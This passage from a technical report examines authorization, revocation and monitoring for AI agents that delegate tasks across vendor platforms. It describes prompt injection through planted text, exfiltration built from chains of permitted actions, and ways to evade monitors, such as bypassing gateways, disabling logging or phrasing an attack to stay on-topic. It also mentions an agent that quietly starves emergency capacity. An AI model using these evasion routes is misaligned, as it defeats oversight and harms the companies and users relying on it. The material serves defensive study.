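*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for US federal agencies, makes the comparison more concrete. It maps every permission to a list of operations, each with a web address pattern and a method such as reading or deleting. The token carries a signed copy of this list, and a proxy blocks any call not on it. When a task crosses into another organisation, the design adds the receiver's required controls to those already in force. A list of operations leaves less room for interpretation than a permission's name,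 but B and C offer different operations, so somebody still has to write a table matching them.

A wrong entry in such a table can defeat an otherwise correct rule. In one of Muruaga's tests, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because his software had classed two data-export tools as ordinary write tools. He reports that an existing rule would have blocked both if they had been classed correctly. A company that maps hundreds of permissions among three vendors should expect similar mistakes, and new ones whenever a vendor changes a product. Refusing any permission that the table does not list is safer than guessing the nearest match.

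### Narrowing through a token service or offline

With token exchange, the agent asks an authorization server for a narrower token at each step. The server can apply the receiver's role, record the step or refuse it. But the server must be reachable every time, and *CAPMAS* (2026) criticises the delay these network requests add. *AIP* (2026) adds that the agent holding a token cannot narrow it without the server. The paper also claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, which is wrong where the server nests the earlier actors in the new token, as the standard allows.

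Macaroons let the holder narrow a token offline. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. The issuer has a secret key *k* and computes the first code from the token's identifier. Each agent then uses the latest code as the key for adding a restriction:

c₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

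c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "this customer only")

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "read warranty terms only")

The purchasing agent adds the first restriction and passes on c₁. The ticketing agent adds the second and passes on c₂, along with the identifier and both restrictions in readable form. If Platform C has *k*, it repeats the three calculations and compares the result with c₂. The customer-records agent cannot remove the second restriction, because it would need c₁ and has only c₂.

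Platform C needs *k* to check a Macaroon, which is a serious drawback between companies because anyone with *k* can also create new tokens. According to *AIP*, Macaroons are therefore suitable within one trust domain where every verifier is trusted. Biscuits avoid this problem because C can check them with the issuer's public key, which can't be used to create them. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a Biscuit as a sequence of blocks with public-key signatures and restrictions written in a small logic language.

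Offline narrowing restricts only the receiver, because the sender still has the broader token. The ticketing agent chooses which restrictions to add, so platform C has to enforce the customer-records agent's role itself. C also has to count uses, because a token marked "one call" can be copied and each copy looks unused.

Speed is a weak reason for Dana to choose the offline method. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) measured about 5.4 microseconds for a token exchange on a laptop. This excludes network time, but even a request that takes several milliseconds is short compared with a language model's response, which takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Dana's three platforms already depend on a shared login service, so a central token service would suit them better. Offline tokens make more sense for agents that lose their connection or start many short-lived helpers.

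### Tying a token to its holder

Someone who steals a narrowed bearer token can still use it for whatever it permits. A sender-constrained token works only for the holder of a particular private key, so a thief would need that key as well.

Two OAuth standards tie a token to its holder. With mutual TLS, the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the caller's certificate in the token, and the receiving platform compares it with the certificate used on the connection. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the caller signs a short statement of each request's method, address and time, and the platform checks the signature against the key identified in the token. Because this statement is sent with the request, it can still reach the application when a gateway ends the encrypted connection.

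Binding a token to a key makes delegation harder, because the customer-records agent cannot use a token bound to the ticketing agent's key. A token service can issue a new token bound to the new holder. An offline token would need an added restriction that names the next agent's key, and every receiver would have to understand and enforce it. Dantuluri and Sundi rate Macaroons and Biscuits as giving only partial support for this.

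The protection also fails if the thief steals the victim's identity as well as the token. Dantuluri and Sundi tested this case on their own software, which accepted the stolen token. They describe the result as a stated assumption of the design. A short-lived SPIFFE identity document would limit how long a stolen identity remains useful, but an intruder who controls the running agent can have it sign new requests without copying anything. A sender-constrained token also does not stop planted text, because the resulting requests come from the genuine ticketing agent.

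### Taking the decision away from the model

Planted text can mislead a model, so a component outside the model, called a policy enforcement point, has to enforce the limits by allowing or refusing each action. It usually runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway has to be the agent's only route to them. If the ticketing agent also has a password for the ticket database, it can bypass the gateway.

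Dantuluri and Sundi checked three popular frameworks for building agents, along with MCP's authorization rules, for eight protective features, including narrowing of authority at each step, sender-constrained tokens, revocation and decisions made outside the model.

| Software | Method of assessment | Built-in confinement |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
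| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Read the specification | Partial |

These frameworks are not presented as authorization systems, so the result shows what developers have to add rather than a defect. It is also weak evidence about ServiceNow, Copilot Studio or Salesforce, which have their own permission systems. For MCP, the paper's two summary tables are inconsistent on key rotation, revocation and audit records, so the "partial" rating is reliable only as a rough description. Existing servers may also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw.

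The researchers then built a broker, a small program that issues tokens and checks every tool call. At each delegation, it creates a short-lived token, limits it to the sub-task and binds it to the receiving agent. The broker blocked four kinds of attack that had succeeded against a deliberately simple system with one shared bearer token. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens.

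In a simulation of 2,000 delegations with 8,100 possible actions, an attacker who controlled a sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the shared token and a mean of 1.5 with the broker. This reduction follows largely from the design, because the broker permits only the actions in the sub-task, and the simulated sub-tasks contained 1.5 actions on average. With a million possible actions, the attacker would still have reached a mean of 1.5. The simulation confirms that the broker enforces its limits, but it does not show whether a company could define such small tasks for real work.

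The experiment did not use a language model, and the researchers have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they assessed. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test.

### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

Even a narrow grant of authority can allow harm. If an agent is allowed to read one customer's file and send one email, it can send that file to a stranger. Both actions are within the grant, so checking each one separately finds nothing wrong.

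Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* deals with this by listing prohibited combinations of actions. The gateway records the types of action that agents take during a task. If the list contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company", the gateway blocks the second after the first. An attacker might avoid that pair by copying the data into a new document and sending it to a colleague. To catch this, the list can also contain longer sequences, which the gateway recognises even when other actions come in between.

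The results depend heavily on the type of attack. On InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents, the pair rules stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of 510 attacks meant to do direct harm. The attacks that got through needed only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person. On AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as office work and banking, the full system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four areas tested.

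Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a prohibited outcome if the list covers every such outcome and the gateway handles actions one at a time. Writing a complete list is the hard part. When he removed a single pair from a list, 39.9% of the data thefts on InjecAgent succeeded. His lists had only three to nine pairs for each area, so a security team could at least review them. But he wrote them for known benchmarks, and a company's administrators would have to identify the outcomes themselves.

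The rules can also block legitimate work, such as a salesperson reading a customer's file and then emailing the customer. On office tasks, the completion rate was 96.2% without the system and 81.5% with it. Simulated human approval for some of the refused actions raised the rate to 86.7%.

A task's history may be split between platforms. If the ticketing agent has a file read on platform C and then sends an email from platform B, each platform may record only its own action. Muruaga's software keeps a separate history for each session, and he acknowledges that an attacker can get around it by reading in one session and sending in another. Dana's company would have to route both actions through one gateway or have the platforms share a history for each task.

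### Checking the details of every call

To stop a payment to the wrong person, a system must check the recipient as well as the type of action. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) does this with a new token for each tool call. The agent specifies the tool and the purpose of the call. A policy engine outside the model then checks the tool, the stated purpose, any required earlier steps and the origin of sensitive details. If every check passes, the engine issues a token for that action, and a separate gateway verifies the token before allowing the call.

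In the banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in the user's request or another trusted source. If the recipient's name appears only in a document the agent has read, the engine denies permission. For Dana's question, the same check would block a request to C for a customer whose name appeared only in the text of the fault report.

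An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. The delegated token covers the same action and resource, cannot allow more calls or expire later, and must allow fewer further delegations. When the second agent makes a call, the gateway works back through the chain, checking every signature and limit and whether any token has been revoked, without relying on earlier results. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds.

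Suresh and Gao tested the system with two language models:

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

The researchers wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks and did not change them after seeing the results, which makes the figures more credible. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks were not adapted to the defence. Without attacks, agents using AgentCap completed 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points fewer tasks than agents without it. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only required the model to write something, which a check on tools cannot stop. Others used details that the policy had not marked as sensitive or sources that it had not labelled.

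Detailed policies can also contradict each other. In a customer-service example, Suresh and Gao found with their analysis software that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another ruled out.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused or abnormal action and, by default, cuts the agent off after the third such action. This contains an agent under attack, but someone who can plant text might trigger this cutoff to disable the ticketing agent for everybody.

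AgentCap's delegation works only within one session under one policy engine, which is its main gap for calls between vendors. Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between separately run agents and MCP servers to future work. To check a call, platform C would again depend on B to report which details came from Dana and which came from a customer's text.

### Stopping a task that is already running

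Suppose the security team learns at 10:02 that an attacker controls the purchasing agent. The team cancels Dana's task, revokes its token and shuts the agent down. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why the purchase may still go through. The task may already have reserved an item with a supplier and placed a message in another service's queue. That service can still turn the reservation into an order because it accepted the message before the cancellation. In A2A, the called agent attempts to cancel a task when asked, but a confirmation does not prove that all the work has stopped.

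Common agent software differs in what work it leaves running. *Airlock* (2026) reports that AutoGen interrupts tools that run in the background but lets other tools and the message in progress finish. OpenAI's Agents SDK does not stop tools that hold up the program while they run. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages continue.

In Zhu and Wang's remedy, the issuer stops creating new authority from the withdrawn grant, and every service that could still act on the grant adds a fence, a check that refuses such actions just before they take effect. In their tests, cancellation alone let a late action through in both cases, and stopping the issuer without a fence let it through in the one case tested. With both measures in place, the service refused the late action, even after a restart. The tests ran locally with simulated services, so they demonstrate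 the mechanism but do not show that any vendor's platform supports it. If a service cannot show that its fence is in place, Zhu and Wang's system reports the outcome as unknown.

#### Revoking the right agents

Other agents may also depend on the withdrawn grant. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that the two obvious approaches can both fail. If the team revokes everything below the purchasing agent, the ticketing agent, which the help desk also uses, loses its authority. If platform A revokes only what it controls, the customer-records agent on platform C may keep authority that came from A.

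Their rule is to revoke an agent only if it has no other valid chain back to a source of authority. If *G* is the graph of delegations and *e* is the withdrawn one, the agents to revoke are:

reachable in G − reachable in G without e

Suppose the purchasing agent and the help desk both delegate to the ticketing agent. The ticketing agent keeps its authority if only one of them withdraws its delegation, but loses it if both do. A system therefore has to consider the two withdrawals together, because working out the effect of each separately and adding the results would wrongly show that no agent loses authority.

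In 13 of 25 test combinations of workflow and input, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The sample is too small to show how common such sharing is in companies, but the ticketing agent is an ordinary example. It must not use the help desk's authority to justify finishing the purchasing agent's task. Zhu and Wang let such work continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another grant that is sufficient by itself. If an attacker controls the ticketing agent itself, the company should revoke all of that agent's authority, even if others rely on the agent.

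#### How long a revoked token keeps working

A platform that checks tokens offline does not contact the issuer, so it may accept a revoked token unless someone sends it notice of the revocation. South lists offline revocation as an area still being explored. Short expiry times limit how long a revoked token keeps working. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which a supervising agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, its sub-agents' credentials expire soon afterwards.

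A platform may also store the result of an earlier check to save time. Patil proposes that the risk of an action determine how often the platform checks again. Every high-risk call requires a fresh check, while a medium-risk agent checks at fixed intervals that its authority is still valid. If the interval is 30 seconds and the agent makes four calls a second, it could make up to 120 more calls after its authority is revoked. For low-risk actions, the company relies on its logs to find misuse afterwards.

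Limiting how many times a permission can be used can be more effective than limiting how long it lasts, because software acts quickly. In one scenario in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), an agent performs 100 actions per time step. A permission that lasts 60 steps would allow up to 6,000 actions, while a permission for 50 uses would run out within the first step. Another scenario simulates a payment system with a chain of three agents and a network delay of ten steps. Even when the revocation was sent immediately, the agents took an average of 14.9 actions after it was sent, close to the 15 expected if each agent acts in half of the ten steps.

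The platform also needs a rule for when the revocation service is unreachable. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) recommends refusing actions with serious consequences until the platform can get current information, and limiting how long it may rely on stored information. An outage would then stop some legitimate work. To answer Dana's question, platform C could reasonably rely on a check made a minute earlier, but it should refuse to change a customer's payment details until it can check again.

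## What monitoring of calls between agents can and cannot catch

A security team can revoke a grant only after somebody suspects an attacker is using it, and the first sign is often in a log. Dana's question about the pump leaves entries in three logs, one on each platform. If the customer-records agent on platform C opens the wrong customer's file, an investigator has to work back from C's log to the cause, which could be Dana, a sentence in a fault report or a stolen credential.

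### What a record of the call needs

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), a case study of a system that runs several agents under fixed rules, lists the minimum to record for each event, including identifiers for the task and the event that led to it, the responsible party, and the reason for any refusal. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds the permission token behind each tool call and the version of the policy that allowed it. An investigator could then find every call that used a particular token after the agent changed its plan.

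For a call between platforms, seven fields cover most of what an investigator needs. With invented values, platform C's entry for Dana's question might look like this:

| Field | Entry in C's log | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | Whose rights C should have applied |
| Agent | Ticketing agent, running copy 7 | Which agent or copy to stop |
| Parent call | The ticketing agent's task for the purchasing agent | Where the request came from |
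| Task | Check the warranty on a pump | Whether the action suited the request |
| Permissions used | Grant for one read of this customer's warranty terms | Whether the agent used Dana's authority or its own |
| Action | Read the warranty terms | What the agent did |
| Result | Allowed, one record returned | Whether the attempt worked and how much data left |

The log should also record refused calls. An agent that requests ten files and gets none has done no damage yet, but the refusals may be the earliest warning of an attack.

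Even a complete entry of this kind omits the text that prompted the action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit records, argues that investigators of a planted instruction need a link from each action to the retrieved content that influenced it. Platform B would therefore have to record that the ticketing agent read the fault report before it called C. That record shows what was in the model's input, but it can't prove which sentence the model acted on.

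### Three logs and no common identifier

Each platform on its own can record only part of the task:

| Platform | What its log can show | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dana's question, the task sent to B and the answer | The fault report, the call to C and the file that C opened |
| B | The task from A, the fault report and the request to C | Dana's original wording and how C produced its answer |
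| C | The ticketing agent's request and the file that C opened | The fault report, the purchasing agent and, unless a token names her, Dana |

Only platform B logs both the call it receives and the call it makes to C, and even B may not record that one led to the other. Suppose the ticketing agent had 30 tasks open when it called C at 10:03. An investigator who has only the time of the call could match it to any of the 30. If an attacker controls B, the log needed to connect the other two platforms' records is also the least trustworthy.

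A shared identifier solves the matching problem. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, gives a whole request one trace identifier, and each call also carries the identifier of the step that made it. If platform A creates the trace identifier and B passes it on to C, searching all three logs for it finds every step, and the step identifiers put them in order. Microsoft has built on this standard to create conventions for tracing groups of agents, and has added them to Azure AI Foundry and to its packages for several agent-building frameworks.

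Every platform in the chain has to cooperate, because the link breaks if B starts a new trace when it calls C. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system for recording what agents do, uses shared identifiers where they exist and treats a match made without one as weaker evidence. Investigators' reports would benefit from the same distinction, because people can easily start treating a link guessed from timestamps as fact once they have heard it repeated.

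A trace identifier is also only a label the caller supplies, so an attacker could copy one from another task or make one up. C should store the identifier next to the caller identity it has verified, but never use the identifier to decide what a caller may do.

The order of calls also does not always show whose authority an agent used. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* cites work showing that different delegations can produce identical logs. For example, the purchasing agent and the help desk may both give the ticketing agent the right to read the same file. Unless the log names the grant, the entry looks the same whichever one the ticketing agent used. If the company has just withdrawn one of the grants, it cannot tell from that entry whether the agent still relied on it. The paper proposes carrying the delegation history in fields that tracing systems already have, so companies would not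 need a separate logging system.

### What Copilot Studio keeps

Copilot Studio shows how far a real product meets these requirements. Microsoft spreads its records over several services, with different gaps in each:

| Record | What it offers | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 telemetry | The user, agent, conversation and tool, within minutes | Leaves out sessions without a login, agents that serve several organisations, and agents with names longer than 42 characters |
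| Purview audit log | Changes to an agent's settings, and who used the agent | Leaves out message text and some channels |
| Conversation transcripts | The steps in a conversation, including calls to other agents and MCP servers | Appear after about 30 minutes of inactivity and last 30 days by default |
| Application Insights | Errors and timing, almost immediately | Works only if somebody connects it, and has less detail on the agent's plan |

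Microsoft's published sample records for Agent 365 cover most of the seven fields. They include the user, the agent, the tool, its input and its output, though the platform shortens long entries and removes sensitive data. They also link each tool call to the agent call that caused it. But the samples have no trace identifier and no field for the permission the agent used. An investigator could reconstruct one conversation from them but might struggle to connect it to a task on ServiceNow.

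Microsoft presents Agent 365 as a way to manage agents on other companies' platforms, but the developers of those agents have to build in the reporting. Even within Copilot Studio, coverage depends on how an agent was built. Pentyala (2026), a developer who writes about Microsoft's tools, reports that agents built on the newer GitHub Copilot software cannot use the Application Insights setting for individual agents, so an administrator has to switch on an export for the whole environment. A company that set up logging one agent at a time could therefore miss these agents.

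### Two documented gaps

When Zenity Labs had one Copilot Studio agent call another, the call appeared on the calling agent's activity page, but the called agent's page stayed empty. In an attack, the calling agent is the attacker's, so the owner of the misused agent is the least likely to notice the call.

It is unclear whether this has changed. According to Microsoft's *Review agent activity*, the activity page shows people only their own interactions with an agent and those in which the agent used their credentials. The owner in Zenity Labs' test might therefore expect to see the emails, which were sent through the owner's login. But Microsoft's guidance does not mention connected agents, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test.

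The calls can at least be recovered from conversation transcripts. Microsoft's guide to transcripts, *Open the Hood*, explains that they show when an agent passed work to a connected agent and what came back. An administrator who can read all the transcripts in an environment could search them for calls to the support agent. That agent's owner may not have such access, and the default 30-day retention period may have passed before anyone thinks to look.

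The other gap concerned changes to the agents themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio created no audit log entry when an editor changed how an agent authenticated its users, changed its Application Insights logging, shared it or published a new version. Microsoft's documentation listed all four administrative changes as logged.

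These omissions were particularly harmful in combination. A malicious editor could remove the login requirement, turn off conversation logging, publish the agent and then question it as an anonymous visitor. Microsoft would not have created its ordinary record of the interaction, because it does so only for logged-in users.

Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it by 5 October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four events then appeared. In November, Datadog found that the events for authentication and Application Insights were missing again. One of the two reappeared some of the time in January 2026. In March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but Datadog still saw it. Datadog sells monitoring software, but it published its test procedure and a dated account of the exchange, so others can check the claim.

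No later test appears to have settled the disagreement. Microsoft still lists all four events as logged, but it also listed them while they were missing. Its list now gives the Application Insights event a slightly shorter name than the one Datadog looked for. This may be a documentation error, but a security team should search for both names.

A company can check this by making a harmless change to a test agent and looking for the entry in the audit log a day later, which is how long Datadog waited. Because the two unreliably logged events concern settings, the company could also save a copy of each agent's settings and compare it with the current ones every night. The comparison would reveal a missing login requirement even if the audit log did not.

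Giving every agent an identity does not fill these gaps. Microsoft told ZDNET that Entra Agent ID "does not, on its own, produce alerts for every cross-agent exploit" unless the customer has configured outside monitoring. Microsoft also advertises access rules that block agents with anomalous activity, but these rules can respond only to activity that a monitor has recorded and classed as anomalous.

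### Which attacks leave a sign

Some attacks leave a sign that a simple rule can find, provided the platforms log the right fields:

| What the attacker does | What the logs may contain | How a monitor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Connects a new agent | A caller that nobody approved | Compare callers with the approved list |
| Reuses a stolen token | One token at an unfamiliar address, or more uses than expected | Compare each use with earlier ones |
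| Tries an action outside the grant | A refusal | Count refusals for each agent |
| Uses a false identity that the platform accepts | An ordinary request from a real user | Look for outside evidence, such as the user's login |
| Misuses valid permissions | Permitted actions | Compare the actions with the task |
| Uses a channel without logging | Nothing | Look for effects in other systems |

Detecting a reused token requires the log to include an identifier for it, but not the token itself. Logging the token would let anyone who can read the log copy the token and use it.

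Monitoring can sometimes detect an attacker who has a valid credential. In the Salesloft Drift thefts, Salesforce accepted the tokens, but the thieves used ordinary scripts to export large volumes of data, which a sales chat product would have little reason to do. A limit on how many records Drift could export in an hour might have raised an alarm on the first day. A patient thief could have stayed under the limit, but the theft would have taken longer.

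A false identity is harder to spot once a platform has accepted it. In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow treated the attacker as the administrator, and according to Costello the conversation logs did not show the impersonation. Sign-in records from other systems can help. If a request arrives in Dana's name and she has not signed in to any of the company's systems that day, someone should investigate. However, this check would also flag a legitimate task she had scheduled to run while on holiday.

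Misuse within valid permissions may involve no suspicious event. In AppOmni's test with the planted support ticket, an administrator's agent read one ticket and updated another, as it might do many times a day. Only comparing these actions with the administrator's request for a summary would have revealed the problem, so the log must include that request.

Lotfi, Karim and colleagues show that such harm doesn't require an attacker. They describe an agent that manages capacity on a mobile network and gradually gives less priority to the emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together they prevent the network from restoring that capacity by a required deadline. To catch this, a monitor would have to add up the changes over time and check the total against the deadline.

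Log analysis cannot detect calls over a channel that nothing records. If the ticketing agent bypasses the gateway, the gateway's log will show nothing unusual. Agent 365 telemetry similarly misses anonymous use of a Copilot Studio agent, because it covers only sessions with a login. Application Insights can still record such use, but Microsoft's *Capture telemetry with Application Insights* notes that an anonymous visitor may get a new random identifier in each conversation. One person's separate conversations could therefore look like those of many visitors.

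### Detectors that look at messages and call graphs

Fixed rules catch only behaviour that someone thought to forbid, so researchers have built detectors that look for unusual behaviour. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), a review of methods for running agents, found that research on detecting security anomalies relies mainly on graphs of how agents interact.

One example is *SentinelAgent: Graph-based Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which is unrelated to Patil's design of the same name. It examines single agents, the links between them and whole paths. For Dana's question, a check on the ticketing agent could detect its use of an unfamiliar tool, a check on a link could detect the agent's first call to platform C, and a check on the path could detect an odd sequence of familiar calls. A language model oversees the agents and can intervene.

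Another design examines the content of messages. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents XG-Guard, which works out the theme of a conversation and gives each agent a score:

anomaly score = distance between the agent's messages and the theme

XG-Guard calculates this for whole sentences and for individual words or parts of words, then combines the two results. The word-level score can also show an analyst which words triggered the alert. XG-Guard defines what is normal by the theme of the current conversation. A single definition for all conversations would fit poorly when agents discuss pumps in one task and invoices in the next.

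This should work well when an attack departs from the subject, as the share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration did. It should work less well when a planted sentence in a fault report asks for another customer's warranty terms, because warranties are the subject and the agents take their usual path. The calculation doesn't include which customer the request should concern. An attacker who knows about the detector can also keep the wording close to the subject or spread the attack over several tasks.

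Both designs need a view of many agents at once. SentinelAgent's path check needs the whole route from A to C, but C sees only the last link. If B and C report to different monitors, each monitor may see only an ordinary call. A detector that learns from past traffic may also flag a new business partner's agents as unusual at first, and may miss an attacker who was already active while it was learning.

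To judge a detector, a company needs to know its recall, which is the share of malicious calls it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless calls it flags by mistake. Both depend on the traffic. In the agent card tests by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, one model's false-positive rate differed widely between two sets of harmless cards, and calls between agents vary far more than cards do.

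A conclusive test of a detector would use live calls between different vendors' platforms, attacks that its developers had not trained it on, and attackers who adapt to it. No such test appears to be public. Until one is, a company could run a detector silently on its own traffic for a few weeks and count the alerts before relying on it.

### A thousand false alarms a day

A detector that does well in a test can still be hard to use, because nearly all calls are harmless. As an invented example, suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On an average day, it would catch 9 malicious calls and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

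true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only nine of the 1,009 alerts are real, fewer than one in a hundred. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes 84 hours, or a full working day for more than ten people. Analysts under that pressure will start closing alerts unread, including some of the real ones.

Better recall would hardly help. A detector that caught every attack but had the same false-positive rate would find one more malicious call a day and still raise a thousand false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 100 a day.

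A company can also combine two detectors or check fewer calls. Both detectors in the next table have the figures above. For the last row, suppose that 2,000 of the calls involve high-risk actions, such as changing permissions or sending data outside the company, and that these include eight of the ten malicious calls.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Malicious calls missed |
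|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all calls | 9 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Either of two detectors | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.1 |
| Both detectors, with unrelated errors | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Both detectors, with related errors | 8.1 | 200 | 1.9 |
| One detector, high-risk calls only | 7.2 | 20 | 2.8 |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes fewer false alarms when their errors are related, as they often will be in practice. A new supplier's agent, for example, may set off both kinds of detector because it uses unfamiliar words and unfamiliar paths. If the errors are unrelated, only 1% of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, which leaves 10. The table's fourth row assumes that the second detector repeats 20% of the first one's mistakes, which leaves 200.

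Combining different kinds of evidence is therefore better than combining two models that read the same messages. For example, a strange message together with a token from an unfamiliar address is more convincing evidence than two models' assessments of the message.

Checking only high-risk calls gives a team about 27 alerts a day, which one person could read in a morning. However, it leaves two malicious calls unexamined, and the detector misses another 0.8 on average. The team needs to choose the list of high-risk actions carefully, because reading a customer's file may look harmless and still be the whole attack.

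Counting calls also makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because if all ten malicious calls belong to one attack, the team needs to notice only one of them. Grouping alerts by task would let an analyst review related calls together, but when a task crosses platforms, this again requires a shared trace identifier.

### Blocking a call or alerting afterwards

An alert may arrive after the damage is done. Telemetry that appears within minutes is fast for logging, but the customer-records agent can release a file in seconds. Transcripts arrive even later, and Datadog allowed a day for audit entries to appear.

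*SAIGuard* (2026) explains why the delay matters between agents. In its model, each agent's response in one round depends on the messages that other agents sent in the round before:

response of agent i in round t = model(question, messages received from round t − 1)

A detector that checks an agent's response can isolate the agent only after it has responded, when it may already have done something irreversible. SAIGuard simulates how an incoming message would spread through the group of agents, compares the result with patterns learned from harmless exchanges, and handles a risky message before the receiving agent acts on it. The simulation adds processing to each exchange and requires a map of which agents communicate with each other. A platform has this map for its own agents but rarely for another company's.

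False alarms do more harm when a detector blocks calls. If the detector in the example blocked calls instead of reporting them, it would stop about 1,000 legitimate calls a day. Dana would get no answer about her pump, and her company would probably switch the detector off within a week.

Blocking works better with rules that have a clear answer. Platform C can refuse an expired token, a caller that is not on the list or a request for a customer not named on the ticket, and it will seldom be wrong if the lists are accurate. A suspicion score of 80% is more useful as a reason to check the message. For an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, the platform can hold the call until a person has checked it. This is feasible at 27 alerts a day but not at 1,009.

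Alerts are still useful when they come too late to prevent the first loss. The team can revoke the token, look for other calls that used it, warn the platforms further along the chain and write a blocking rule based on what it learns. But if the log is missing the parent call or the permissions used, the team may have to shut down every agent that could have been involved.

### What companies can share

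The most useful logs are also sensitive. A full record of Dana's question contains a customer's words, the terms of a warranty and information about how Dana works. If platform C belonged to a supplier, Dana's company might not want to send it such a record, or might have no right to.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends removing sensitive content, limiting how long companies keep it, or storing a summary of where an agent's information came from. Each of these can remove what an investigator needs. If the log replaces the fault report with "customer text", nobody can later see the sentence planted in it. Agent 365 telemetry hides sensitive data from a company's own administrators, and transcripts leave out the answers a thief would most want, those based on sensitive SharePoint documents.

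Visibility is also limited within a single company. Microsoft lets people view the activity of agents they have used in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not other people's activity, and administrators do not get the detailed timeline in that view. Dana is well placed to recognise a request she never made, but the security team would have to get the details from another record.

Deciding how long to keep logs involves a similar trade-off. In the Salesloft case, the intruder had access to the company's code storage from March and stole data from Salesforce in August. By then, logs kept for only 30 days would no longer have shown how the intruder got in. Keeping everything for a year would have preserved that evidence, but it would also have left a year of customers' correspondence for another intruder to steal.

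Two companies can often investigate together without exchanging content. They could share only the trace identifier, the time, the agent's name, the type of action and the result. If C finds a suspicious request, it sends B the trace identifier and B looks up the fault report itself. This works as long as both companies are honest and not in dispute with each other.

*Agent Flight Recorder* considers the harder case, in which one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, the result causes harm, and the companies disagree about who authorised the task. A neutral party must then be able to check the record without trusting either company. One common method is to store a short fingerprint of each log entry with a third party. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain for this. If either company later changes an entry, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint.

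The fingerprint shows that nobody changed the entry after the deposit, but not that the entry was true or that the company recorded every call. It protects privacy only if outsiders cannot guess the entry's content. Someone who knows that an entry contains little besides a six-digit customer number can compute the fingerprint for all one million possibilities and find the match, so the company should add a long random value to each entry before computing its fingerprint.

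Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point out that activity logs for agents are neither standard nor mandatory, and that keeping them costs money and reduces privacy. Dana's company can more easily monitor calls among its own three platforms, because it is the customer of all three vendors and can copy their logs to one place. With a supplier, it would have to agree in advance on which identifiers to pass along, how long each side keeps its records and whom to call at night, because once an incident has begun, the supplier's lawyers may well advise against sharing anything.
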